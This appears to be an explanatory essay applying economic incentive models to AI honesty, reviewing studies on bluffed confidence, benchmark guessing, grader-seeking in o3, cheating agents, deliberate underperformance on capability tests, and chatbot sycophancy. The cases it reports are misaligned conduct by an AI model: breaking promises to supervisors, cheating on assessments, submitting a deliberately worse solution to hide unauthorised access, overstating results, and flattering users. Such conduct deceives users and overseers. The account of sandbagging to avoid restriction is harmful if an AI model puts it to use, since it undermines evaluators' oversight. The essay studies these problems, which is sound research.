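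Developers who keep the versions that look best could also end up with a model that guesses instead of admitting ignorance. Suppose two versions of a model each know the answers to 60% of the questions on a test. One admits ignorance on the rest. The other guesses and is right a quarter of the time, so it scores 70%. A developer who keeps the higher scorer keeps the one that guesses, although neither version has any stake in the result. The developer is the one with career concerns, as it is when it tunes a model to a benchmark. Evidence of such selection would be a difference in guessing between the versions that developers keep and those they discard.

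### What training rewards

*On the Fundamental Limits of LLMs at Scale* (2025) argues that training on human ratings can favour bluffing, because raters often prefer confident, fluent answers to hedged ones. But a model that sounds confident may just have learned a habit. In *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026), Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues tested more specifically whether a model's behaviour depends on what it believes its grader wants.

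The researchers took versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different stages of one training run, before any safety training, and further trained two copies of each on invented documents, such as memos and news articles. One copy's documents said that the grader rewarded finishing the task at all costs while OpenAI's leadership wanted honesty. The other copy's documents said the reverse. Both copies then faced a coding task in which they had to promise a supervisor not to use an editing tool that they needed to finish the task.

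| Version of o3 | Broke the promise when the grader wanted the task finished | Broke the promise when the grader wanted honesty |
|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% |

The grader's supposed wishes made a difference of 16 percentage points early in training and 78 late. Højmark and colleagues found a similar trend with harmless choices of coding style, such as single or double quotation marks. As training continued, the models increasingly sided with the grader against users or leadership, while their choices between users and leadership changed much less. The trend was clear on some coding tasks and weak on others, and it comes from a single training run.

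This is good evidence that training can make a model aim to satisfy its grader, but the grader in these tests favored honesty, finished tasks or a certain coding style, not an impression of ability. Højmark and colleagues also point out that a model may seek approval for its own sake or as a means to something else, such as avoiding modification. Only the second would be a career concern in Holmström's sense, and their method can't distinguish the two.

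### The Confidence Game

*The Confidence Game* (Arghal, Sarkar and Saeedi Bidokhti, 2026) models an AI agent that plans ahead. In each of two rounds, a user has a task worth $r$ to her. She can do it herself, which always works but takes effort $e$, or pay the agent a fee $c$ to try. The agent privately knows its chance of success and reports it to her as high or low.

Doing the task herself leaves her with $r-e$. If the agent's chance of success is $p$, delegating gives her $rp-c$ on average, so she should delegate when

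$$p > 1-\frac{e-c}{r}.$$

With $r=1$, $e=0.50$ and $c=0.10$, the threshold is 0.60. The agent's chance of success is 0.85 on easy tasks and 0.15 on hard ones, so she wants to delegate only the easy ones.

The principal is uncertain about both the agent's honesty and its ability. An honest agent always reports the truth, while a strategic one reports whatever earns it the most in fees. An able agent finds 80% of tasks easy, and a less able one finds 20% easy. If the principal delegates a task, she sees whether the agent succeeded. Otherwise, she does not.

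A single result can move her beliefs about the agent's ability and honesty in opposite directions. Suppose she initially thinks the agent is equally likely to be honest or strategic, and equally likely to be able or not. She also expects strategic agents always to claim high confidence. If the agent claims high confidence and succeeds, her belief that it is able rises from 50% to 75%, but her belief that it is honest falls from 50% to 46% because strategic agents make that claim more often.

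Full honesty can't be an equilibrium. If the user expected every agent to tell the truth, she would take a high report as proof that the task was easy and blame any failure on bad luck. A strategic agent with a hard task could then claim high confidence, collect the fee and lose nothing by failing. In the example, the claim would raise her belief in its ability from 50% to 80%. Admitting the task was hard would lower that belief to 20%, and the agent would lose the next job as well.

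Bluffing becomes risky for the agent once she expects it. In the example, a failure after a high report cuts her belief that the agent is honest from 50% to 13%, and she won't delegate to it again. If the agent admits that a task is hard, she concludes that it is honest and will trust its next high report. So bluffing on a hard task earns one fee now and has a 15% chance of earning another later, while telling the truth earns nothing now but guarantees a fee later. The agent bluffs on every hard task if it puts more than about 46% of its weight on the current round.

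A more patient agent bluffs on only some hard tasks. It can't stop altogether, because the user would then go back to blaming failures on bad luck. A very good reputation leads to more bluffing. If the user thought the agent 90% likely to be honest and 90% likely to be able, she would still trust it after one failure, so a strategic agent would bluff on every hard task, however patient it was.

Claiming low confidence on an easy task helps an agent only if the user treats a low report as at least as good a sign as a high one. Honest agents make this reading less plausible, because they always report easy tasks as easy. Arghal and colleagues prove that such under-reporting can occur in equilibrium only when the user thinks the agent is less than 50% likely to be honest. Strategic agents then report easy tasks as hard to win them, and report some hard tasks as easy so that the user will turn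 them down and never see them fail.

### A language model plays the game

Arghal and colleagues used gpt-oss-120b, a language model that OpenAI released in 2025 with downloadable weights, as the agent. They told the model its true chance of success, what the user believed about it, and how much weight to put on each round. They tested 25 combinations of beliefs at each of four levels of patience, for 100 states in total, and asked the model about 20 easy and 20 hard tasks in each state.

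The model claimed high confidence on 56% of the tasks it had been told it would probably fail. It under-reported its confidence on only about 2% of the easy tasks. The table shows how often it overstated its confidence on hard tasks, with the theory's prediction in brackets.

| Weight on the current round | Trust would survive a failure | Trust would not survive a failure | User would never delegate |
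|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 55% (100%) | 57% (57%) | 38% |
| 25% | 64% (100%) | 59% (57%) | 50% |
| 45% | 58% (100%) | 53% (57%) | 46% |
| 65% | 75% (100%) | 69% (100%) | 53% |

The model bluffed more when it had to put most weight on the current round, as the theory predicts for an agent with a fragile reputation. But it behaved much the same when its reputation was safe. Arghal and colleagues attribute this to the model misjudging the user. They asked the model to estimate its earnings from each report, and when the estimates differed, its choice matched them 95% of the time. However, it estimated that it would earn less than half of the next fee even when that fee was guaranteed. A model that judged users better would therefore bluff more in this game.

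In the states in the last column, the theory predicts that the user will ignore every report, so a bluff should gain nothing, yet the model still bluffed about half the time. Its instructions described it as a "strategic" agent whose reports need not be true, and some of its bluffing may be a response to that description rather than to the payoffs. The bluffing rate also varied with the wording, from 56% to 86% of hard tasks across five versions of the instructions.

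Arghal and colleagues also gave the model real multiple-choice questions in mathematics, first on their own and then as part of the game. This time the model had to estimate its own chance of being right.

| | Asked plainly | Asked in the game |
|---|---|---|
| Average stated confidence | 0.822 | 0.858 |
| Share of answers that were right | 0.726 | 0.665 |
| Overconfidence | 0.096 | 0.192 |
| Extra confidence on right answers compared with wrong ones | 0.285 | 0.139 |

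Overconfidence doubled, but a rise in stated confidence accounts for little more than a third of the increase. The rest came from a drop in accuracy that Arghal and colleagues could not explain. The last row is better evidence of distorted reporting, because the model's stated confidence separated its right answers from its wrong ones only half as well in the game.

Suppose that half of tasks are easy and half of agents are honest. If every agent told the truth, the user would gain 0.25 on each easy task, or 0.125 per task overall. If strategic agents bluff on 56% of hard tasks, she loses 0.45 on each bluff, or 0.063 per task overall, which is half of her gain. Knowing about the bluffing wouldn't help her, because a high report would still mean a 70% chance of success and she would still be right to delegate.

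Arghal and colleagues calculate that a user who takes reports at face value loses an average of 68% of the possible gains from delegation across all 100 states and both rounds. About 71% of that loss would remain however sceptical the user was. The experiment ran only the first round, so these figures combine the model's behaviour in that round with an assumption that strategic agents always bluff in the second.

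The user was also a formula that applied Bayes' rule perfectly, and the fees existed only in the instructions. So the experiment shows that one model can plan for its reputation, imperfectly, when someone gives it a motive, but not that models in ordinary use have one.

Another experiment suggests that models may not play such games strategically even when they have a reason to. In *Truthful AI Advisors*, Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026) told eight models a number between 0 and 1 and asked them to advise a listener who wanted to choose that number. The model's payoff was highest if the listener chose a slightly larger number, and the difference between the two numbers was the model's bias. In theory, the adviser should reveal only a rough range. Instead, the models typically stated the true number plus their bias, for example 0.52 when the truth was 0.40 and the bias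 was 0.12. A listener who knows the bias can subtract it and recover the truth. Telling the models to maximise their payoff made almost no difference.

Like equal benchmark tuning, a fixed exaggeration is harmless because the user can correct for it. The user in the Confidence Game can't make this correction, because a report has only two values and she doesn't know which agents are bluffing.

### Guessing and overstated results

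A model can overstate its knowledge without taking a user's future decisions into account. In *Why Language Models Hallucinate*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2025) asked the same model for Kalai's birthday three times, telling it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different wrong dates.

Kalai and colleagues blame the way developers test models. If a right answer earns one point, and a wrong answer and "I don't know" both earn nothing, a guess with even a 1% chance of being right scores higher on average than admitting ignorance. They found that nine of ten popular benchmarks gave no credit for admitting ignorance, while the tenth gave partial credit. Such scoring can encourage guessing through both training and selection, as in the example of the two versions.

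Human experts may also guess, because listeners could take silence as a sign of incompetence. A model's incentive to guess on a benchmark comes from the scoring, which counts only right answers, so the incentive would remain even if everyone knew exactly how able the model was.

An account of a long research project is much harder to check than guesses on a benchmark. In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?*, Owen and Bye (2026) report a test in which Epoch AI asked AI agents to invent a training technique as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. The best attempts achieved 15% of the human technique's improvement, after experiments that used thousands of dollars' worth of computing time. The article concludes that AI cannot yet automate such research, but the agents' write-ups overstated their results.

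The overstatement could have arisen because graders reward impressive write-ups, or because the agents misjudged what the experiments showed. One test would be to tell some agents that a researcher will rerun every experiment. If this made their write-ups more accurate, weak checking was at least part of the reason for the original overstatement.

Agents also cheat on tests of ability. *CHEATBENCH* (Phan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) gave nine agents difficult tasks, each with a hidden opportunity to cheat. In one, a manager wanted to assess the agent's skill at designing proteins, and a leftover file showed where to find a colleague's designs. Agents cheated on this task in 10% to 100% of attempts, depending on the agent. In one case, Claude Opus 5 wrote that using the colleague's work would misrepresent its abilities, then opened the file in its next step.

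That remark shows that the model could connect cheating with a false impression of its ability, but it cheated anyway. The cheating could come from a general drive to complete tasks. To attribute it to a wish to look capable, we would need to see the agent cheat less on the same task when nobody was assessing it.

### Reasons to look less capable

A regulator may restrict systems that score above a set limit on a test of dangerous skills, and a developer may delay their release or watch them more closely. A system that planned ahead and wanted to avoid this would have a reason to do badly on the test. Training and selection could also produce low scores if developers favoured versions that stayed below the limit.

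An AI system that deliberately lowers its score on a capability test is signal jamming in reverse. Suppose an evaluator starts with an estimate of 0, gives it the same weight as the test result and restricts any system whose estimated capability is above 1. A system that would score 3 receives an estimate of 1.5, so it has to hold its score down to 2 to avoid restriction. If the evaluator expects this and adds 1 back to every score, holding back no longer helps. But a system that doesn't hold back will then look more capable than it is, and may face restrictions it doesn't need.

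Holding back is also easier than exaggerating, because a capable system can fail a test deliberately, while a weak one can't pass without luck or cheating. A good score obtained honestly is therefore strong evidence of ability, but a poor score is only weak evidence of inability.

In the Confidence Game, the agent understates its chances of success to win work from a user who takes low reports as a sign of high chances. That condition doesn't apply to a system facing restrictions, which would understate its chances because the evaluator takes low scores at face value.

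Arghal and colleagues cite earlier work showing that prompts or extra training can make models underperform selectively on tests of dangerous abilities. This shows that models can hold back, but not that they do so for their own reasons. Højmark and colleagues describe a case that comes closer, in which Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview obtained the answers to a task without permission and then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". But the model was apparently hiding how it got the answers, rather than how capable it was.

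### Penalties and checks

Kalai and colleagues propose a change to the scoring of ordinary benchmarks. Each question would tell the model to answer only if its confidence is above some level $t$. A right answer would earn 1 point, "I don't know" would earn 0 and a wrong answer would lose $t/(1-t)$ points. A model with a probability $p$ of being right would then expect

$$p-(1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

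from answering, which is positive only when $p$ is above $t$. If $t$ is 0.5, a wrong answer costs 1 point. The version of the model that guessed would drop from 70% to 40%, while the version that admitted ignorance would stay at 60%, so the developer would keep the honest one. Kalai and colleagues want this rule in the main benchmarks because a separate test of honesty would carry little weight beside the many tests that reward guessing.

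Agents that earn something from being chosen need a penalty of the right size to keep them honest. If a strategic agent in the last round of the Confidence Game had to pay a fine whenever it failed a delegated task, any fine between about 0.12 and 0.67 would make honesty its best choice. A smaller fine would still let it gain on average by bluffing on hard tasks, and a larger one would make it turn down easy tasks too, because even those fail 15% of the time.

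Economists have designed scoring rules under which forecasters do best by reporting the probability they believe. Arghal and colleagues note that this guarantee can fail when the forecaster has an interest in the decision that follows, as does an agent that benefits from getting the work. The user in their game also cannot impose a penalty.

Developers can build penalties into training, but a model may then learn to satisfy the grader instead of becoming honest. The late version of o3 mostly kept its promise when it believed that the grader rewarded honesty, and mostly broke it otherwise. Phan and colleagues report that Anthropic undid part of a training run after agents learned to earn an honesty reward by adding excessive disclaimers.

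Users can also occasionally let an agent attempt a task it has called hard, which shows them an outcome they would normally never see. If the agent's reports are true, it should succeed at 15% of these tasks, so frequent successes would expose under-reporting. But the user would lose 0.45 on average each time she checked a truly hard task, as much as she loses from a bluff, because she would otherwise have done the task herself. If she checked one rejected task in ten, she would lose about 0.045 per rejection. Such checks would have done little about gpt-oss-120b's main fault, because it hardly ever under-reported.

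Bluffing lowers an agent's success rate on the tasks that users accept. An honest agent succeeds on 85% of the tasks it calls easy. If easy and hard tasks are equally common, an agent that also calls 56% of the hard tasks easy succeeds on 60% of the tasks it calls easy. Over 20 accepted tasks, the honest agent would succeed on about 17 on average, and the bluffing agent on about 12. Two rounds are too few to detect this difference, but a company that uses the same agent every day, or a service that pools many users' results, could soon detect it.

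## Chatbots judged side by side

A user with only one task can't wait for an agent to build up a record, but she can ask two chatbots the same question and choose the better answer. Developers collect many such choices. In a common method, reinforcement learning from human feedback, they train a second model to predict which answers people prefer, then train the chatbot to give answers that this model scores highly. They also use side-by-side comparisons to decide which version to release.

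Hörner and Onuchic (2026) ask in *Separating the Wheat from the Chaff* whether such choices reward honesty. An adviser who speaks alone usually slants her report towards what the listener already believes. They show that competition between two speakers can keep the better informed one honest, provided the listener decides close cases in a particular way.

### One speaker who knows and one who guesses

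Suppose the true answer to a question is a number between −1 and 1, with every value equally likely. One speaker knows the answer and the other knows nothing. One chatbot, for example, might have the document or search tool needed to answer the question, while the other has to make something up. Each speaker wants only to be chosen. The judge wants to choose the informed speaker, and at first she thinks each is equally likely to be informed.

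The judge also has a private signal about the answer, equal to the truth plus an error between −0.5 and 0.5, with every value in that range equally likely. If her signal is 0.2, the truth must lie between −0.3 and 0.7.

Suppose for now that the informed speaker tells the truth and the uninformed one picks a number at random from the whole range. If the judge hears 0.6 and −0.5, she can rule out −0.5, so she knows who is informed and what the truth is. If she hears 0.6 and 0.1, both answers are possible. The second is closer to her signal, but an error of 0.4 is just as likely as an error of 0.1, so she can't tell which speaker is informed.

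If she breaks ties by tossing a coin, the uninformed speaker won't want to pick at random. An answer of 0 fits her signal half the time, while an answer of 1 fits less often because her signal must be at least 0.5. The table shows the uninformed speaker's chances.

| Uninformed speaker's answer | Chance that it fits the judge's signal | Chance of being chosen if ties are random | Share of ties it must win for all answers to do equally well |
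|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 25% | 42% |
| 0.5 or −0.5 | 44% | 22% | 48% |
| 1 or −1 | 25% | 13% | 83% |

If the judge picks at random when both answers fit her signal, the uninformed speaker does best by staying near the middle, which is pandering. She can remove this incentive by favouring the more extreme answer in these ties, meaning the one that seemed less likely in advance to fit her signal. Under one rule that works, the more extreme answer wins 67% of ties if it is 0.6 and 83% if it is 1. The uninformed speaker then has a 21% chance of being chosen whatever it says, so it loses nothing by picking at random.

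The informed speaker still has reason to tell the truth, even though extreme answers now win most ties, because the truth always fits the judge's signal and an exaggeration may not. If the truth is 0.5, an informed speaker who says so is chosen about 77% of the time. If he says 0.8 instead, his answer fails to fit 30% of the time, and his chance of being chosen falls to about 67%, assuming the judge tosses a coin when neither answer fits. Even if she always chose him in those cases, his chance would be only 75%.

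Random ties would eventually undermine the informed speaker's honesty too. Suppose they lead the uninformed speaker to keep its answers between −0.5 and 0.5. Then any answer outside that range that fits the judge's signal must come from the informed speaker. If the truth is 0.45, he can raise his chance of being chosen from 73% to at least 94% by saying 0.51.

This explains the difference from Ottaviani and Sørensen's model, in which the expert's reward is the listener's belief about her ability. In that model, two speakers who seem equally credible must get equal rewards, which has the same effect as tossing a coin to choose between them. A judge who must choose one, however, can treat equally credible speakers differently without being worse off.

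In the example, the judge can identify the informed speaker with certainty 58% of the time and, counting lucky guesses, chooses correctly 79% of the time. If her error could be as large as 1, these figures would fall to 33% and 67%. Hörner and Onuchic prove that no other procedure, including a debate between the speakers, would let her choose correctly more often.

### The shape of invented answers

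The basic model predicts that an uninformed speaker's invented answers, called hallucinations in chatbots, have exactly the same distribution as true answers. Someone who saw only a list of invented answers couldn't tell it from a list of true ones. The invented answers are wrong because they are unrelated to the questions.

Three changes to the model move invented answers towards what the judge finds plausible. The first allows extreme truths to be rare. Suppose the probability distribution of true answers peaks at 0 and falls linearly to zero at 1 and −1. The uninformed speaker then keeps its answers between about −0.77 and 0.77, although about 5% of true answers lie outside that range.

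Unequal reputations also affect the answers that uninformed speakers invent. If the judge initially thinks one speaker is 60% likely to be the informed one, that speaker, when uninformed, invents answers only between −0.67 and 0.67. The judge is more willing to give it the benefit of the doubt, so it mainly needs an answer that fits. The less trusted speaker, when uninformed, still uses the whole range. A chatbot with a good reputation should therefore make less extreme mistakes than an unknown one.

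In the third case, the judge's errors have no fixed limit, but large ones are rare. The uninformed speaker then uses the whole range of answers but gives moderate ones more often than the truth is moderate. The informed speaker is honest in all three cases.

### What the result depends on

The model assumes that exactly one speaker is informed and that both speakers know which. This suits a contest between a chatbot with a search tool and one without, but it suits training less well when both answers come from the same model, since they will often rest on the same information. Hörner and Onuchic show that neither speaker needs to be perfectly informed or wholly ignorant, as long as the less informed one knows only a noisy version of what the other knows. If each has independent information about the truth, their argument for honesty no longer applies.

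The judge also has to know how each speaker behaves and draw the right conclusion from what she hears. She must also break ties in the right proportions, even though both speakers are then equally likely to be informed and she gains nothing by it. If she favored the more familiar answer in ties, she would be right just as often at first, but the uninformed speaker would soon learn to pander. The theorem describes the best equilibrium for her, but the model has others, including one in which both speakers talk nonsense and she chooses at random.

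A less obvious assumption is that the judge never rules out the truth. Suppose she has a firm misconception. The truth is 0.1, but her signal is 0.9 and she believes it can't be off by more than 0.5. She will reject the honest answer of 0.1 and accept an invented answer of 0.6. Many chatbot tests create this situation by having the user state a false belief and checking whether the chatbot agrees.

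### Early evidence that people reward agreement

Researchers use the term "sycophancy" for agreeing with users instead of telling them the truth. In *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2023) found it in all five assistants they tested, from Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. For example, when a user questioned a correct answer, Claude 1.3 wrongly admitted a mistake 98% of the time.

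To see whether human choices were responsible, Sharma and colleagues analysed 15,000 pairs of answers from a dataset used to train assistants. They had GPT-4 label each pair on 23 features, such as which answer was more truthful, and used the labels to predict which answer people had preferred. Matching the user's views was one of the best predictors. But truthfulness also helped, and no single feature changed an answer's chance of being preferred by more than about 6 percentage points.

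They also wrote answers to 266 common misconceptions. The preference model used to train Claude 2 scored a persuasive answer that endorsed the misconception above a bare correction 95% of the time. It usually scored an explained correction above the persuasive answer, but on the hardest misconceptions it scored the false answer higher 45% of the time. Crowd workers, who had no internet access, also tended to prefer the explained correction, but less reliably on harder items. We would expect roughly the same from Hörner and Onuchic's judge when her signal is poor. But the workers were judging somebody else's misconception, so the experiment doesn't capture people's wish to hear that they are right.

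### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

On Friday 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then one of ChatGPT's main models. According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. OpenAI changed the model's instructions late on Sunday and began restoring the earlier version on Monday.

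The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI thought this and other changes had together weakened the main reward, which had been holding sycophancy in check. Before the release, OpenAI tried the model on a small number of users, partly through side-by-side comparisons, and they seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI's release checks didn't include a test for sycophancy, and it went ahead because of the users' reactions.

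The episode shows that users' approval can mislead a developer about which version to release. It is weaker evidence about the effects of training on comparisons, because users give a thumbs-up to one answer by itself, with no tie between two answers to break, and because OpenAI changed several things at once.

### How a small preference can grow

Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia (2026), in *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy*, worked out how a mild liking for agreement can become a strong habit. Suppose a user states a false belief, and people prefer an answer that agrees with it to one that corrects it 60% of the time. In the standard method, the difference between the two answers' rewards is the logarithm of the odds, here $\ln(0.6/0.4) = 0.41$. Training then multiplies the odds that the chatbot agrees by

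$$e^{\beta \times 0.41} = 1.5^{\beta},$$

where $\beta$ measures how hard the developer pushes for high rewards. A chatbot that agreed 20% of the time before training would agree 27% of the time with $\beta=1$ and 65% with $\beta=5$.

By the same arithmetic, training can also make truthful answers more common. If people preferred the correction 60% of the time, training with $\beta=5$ would cut agreement from 20% to about 3%. The effect depends on which answer earns the higher reward for a particular question.

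Shapira and colleagues took factual questions in which the user suggested a wrong answer or challenged a right one. For each question, they generated 64 answers that agreed with the user and 64 that corrected her, and scored them with publicly available reward models. On roughly 30–40% of the questions, the answers that agreed scored higher on average. When they generated several answers and kept the one with the highest reward, sycophancy rose on those questions and fell on the others, as the theory predicts.

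They propose subtracting a penalty from the reward whenever an answer agrees with a false belief. In the example, a penalty of 0.41 would cancel the effect exactly. But the developer needs a reliable way to detect such agreement, and a chatbot under strong training pressure may find weaknesses in the detection method.

### What people choose now

More recent data suggest that the preference for agreement is modest overall and varies greatly with who is choosing. In *From Preference Data to Personalization*, Bhattacharjee, Sheynin and colleagues (2026) used an AI grader to score how far each answer endorsed the user's claims and whether those claims were sound. The grader matched the majority view of human labellers about 92% of the time. The table shows, in percentage points, how much more often the more agreeable answer was preferred than the less agreeable one.

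| Source of the choices | All claims | Valid factual claims | Invalid claims about morals or relationships |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chatbot Arena: users judging answers to their own questions | +8.6 | +14.2 | +23.4 |
| HH-RLHF: crowd workers judging as if they were the user | +10.6 | +14.5 | +3.4 |
| Community Alignment: annotators in five countries | +1.5 | +4.1 | −2.3 |

The middle column is no cause for concern, because agreeing with a valid claim is correct. The last column shows that people on Chatbot Arena favoured agreeable answers most strongly when their claims about morals or relationships were wrong, while Community Alignment's annotators slightly favoured correction. This fits a conjecture by Shapira and colleagues that choices are more biased when the person who wrote the question also judges the answers. But the three projects also differ in their questions and instructions, so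 the comparison can't isolate that cause.

These figures count against the tie-breaking rule that Hörner and Onuchic's result needs, which is that a judge who finds two answers equally credible favours the less expected one. If the less expected answer is the one that contradicts the user, Chatbot Arena's users tend to favour the other. The evidence is indirect, because nobody recorded which pairs the users considered equally credible.

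Experiments with users suggest why they might lean that way. Naveed and Fain (2026), in *Mind the Accuracy-Approval Gap*, gave GPT-5.4-mini four sets of instructions. When a simulated user repeatedly pressed it towards wrong answers, it was 82% accurate when told to put accuracy first, 60% with no special instructions and 9% when told to agree. They then had 200 people discuss policy questions with one of the versions, and another 198 get feedback on emails from one. People rated the accuracy-first version significantly less respectful and satisfying than the others, and trusted it less than the version with no special instructions.

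The agreeable versions scored no better than the one with no special instructions, perhaps because that one was already quite sycophantic. *Sycophantic AI Decreases Prosocial Intentions and Promotes Dependence* (2025), by contrast, found that sycophantic answers significantly increased people's trust in the AI, their rating of its answers and their willingness to use it again. The answers also made people more convinced they were in the right. Hörner and Onuchic's judge cares only about finding the informed speaker, but people also seem to reward an assistant for how it treats them. Neither experiment's evidence for this came from people choosing between two answers seen together.

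### Whether those choices are the main cause

Even if people reward agreement, a chatbot may have learned to agree before it was trained on their preferences. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) tested three small open models (SmolLM3, OLMo 3 and Tülu 3) after each stage of training. A model learns first to predict text, then from example answers, and then from preferences between answers. Two of the three models went through a further stage that rewarded answers a program could check. These are the three models' average rates of sycophancy.

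| Test | Text prediction only | After example answers | After preferences | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer when challenged | 68% | 55% | 52% | 52% |
| Agrees with the user's stated opinion | 72% | 85% | 89% | 93% |
| Spares the user's feelings in personal advice | 47% | 78% | 79% | 78% |

Most of the sycophancy was there before preference training, which raised it in only four of the nine combinations of model and test, by 4.2 points on average. Sharma and colleagues had noticed something similar in Claude 2, and added that training should have removed it if the preference model strongly discouraged sycophancy. Yang and colleagues' results make it similarly hard to argue that comparisons reward honesty, since the choices did little to correct the sycophancy, even if they may not have created it.

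This doesn't contradict the theory of Shapira and colleagues, which predicts more sycophancy on some questions and less on others, so the average may hardly change. The results from three small open models also don't show how much preference training matters in the largest commercial models, whose developers don't publish each training stage.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues gave 14 commercial models, including GPT-5.2, Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude 4.6 Opus, 3,298 messages designed to invite unwarranted agreement. The rate of such agreement ranged from 0.2% to 48% across models. Placing a short profile of the user just before the message raised the rate for every model, by 7 percentage points on average. The increase was 0.3 points for Claude 4.6 Opus and 21 for GPT-4o Mini. A profile of a different person made little difference.

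The profile works much like the hint Prendergast's employee had about her boss's opinion. The models also gave way more often to users who seemed closed to disagreement (34%) than to those who seemed most open to it (14%). Both results resemble pandering, but the behaviour must come from habits learned in training, because the users were invented and each model answered alone, with no reward depending on its reply.

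### Testing the theory itself

None of these studies tests Hörner and Onuchic's predictions. The studies measure whether chatbots agree with users, but not whether an uninformed chatbot's answers have the same spread as the truth, or how people choose between two answers they find equally believable.

Hörner and Onuchic suggest changing the subject of the questions, or what evaluators know about each system's identity and reputation, to see whether the system's errors move towards what people already believe. A researcher could ask two copies of a model the same numerical questions and give only one the documents needed to answer them. Evaluators would give their own estimate and a plausible range before choosing between the answers. Their choices would show whether they favour the less expected answer when both lie within that range, and how often a firm misconception leads them to reject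 the truth.

The predictions about invented answers describe a speaker that has adapted to its judge, so the researcher would also have to train the uninformed copy on the evaluators' choices for some time before comparing its answers with the true ones. If the theory is right, telling evaluators that one copy comes from a more reliable developer should make that copy's invented answers more cautious.
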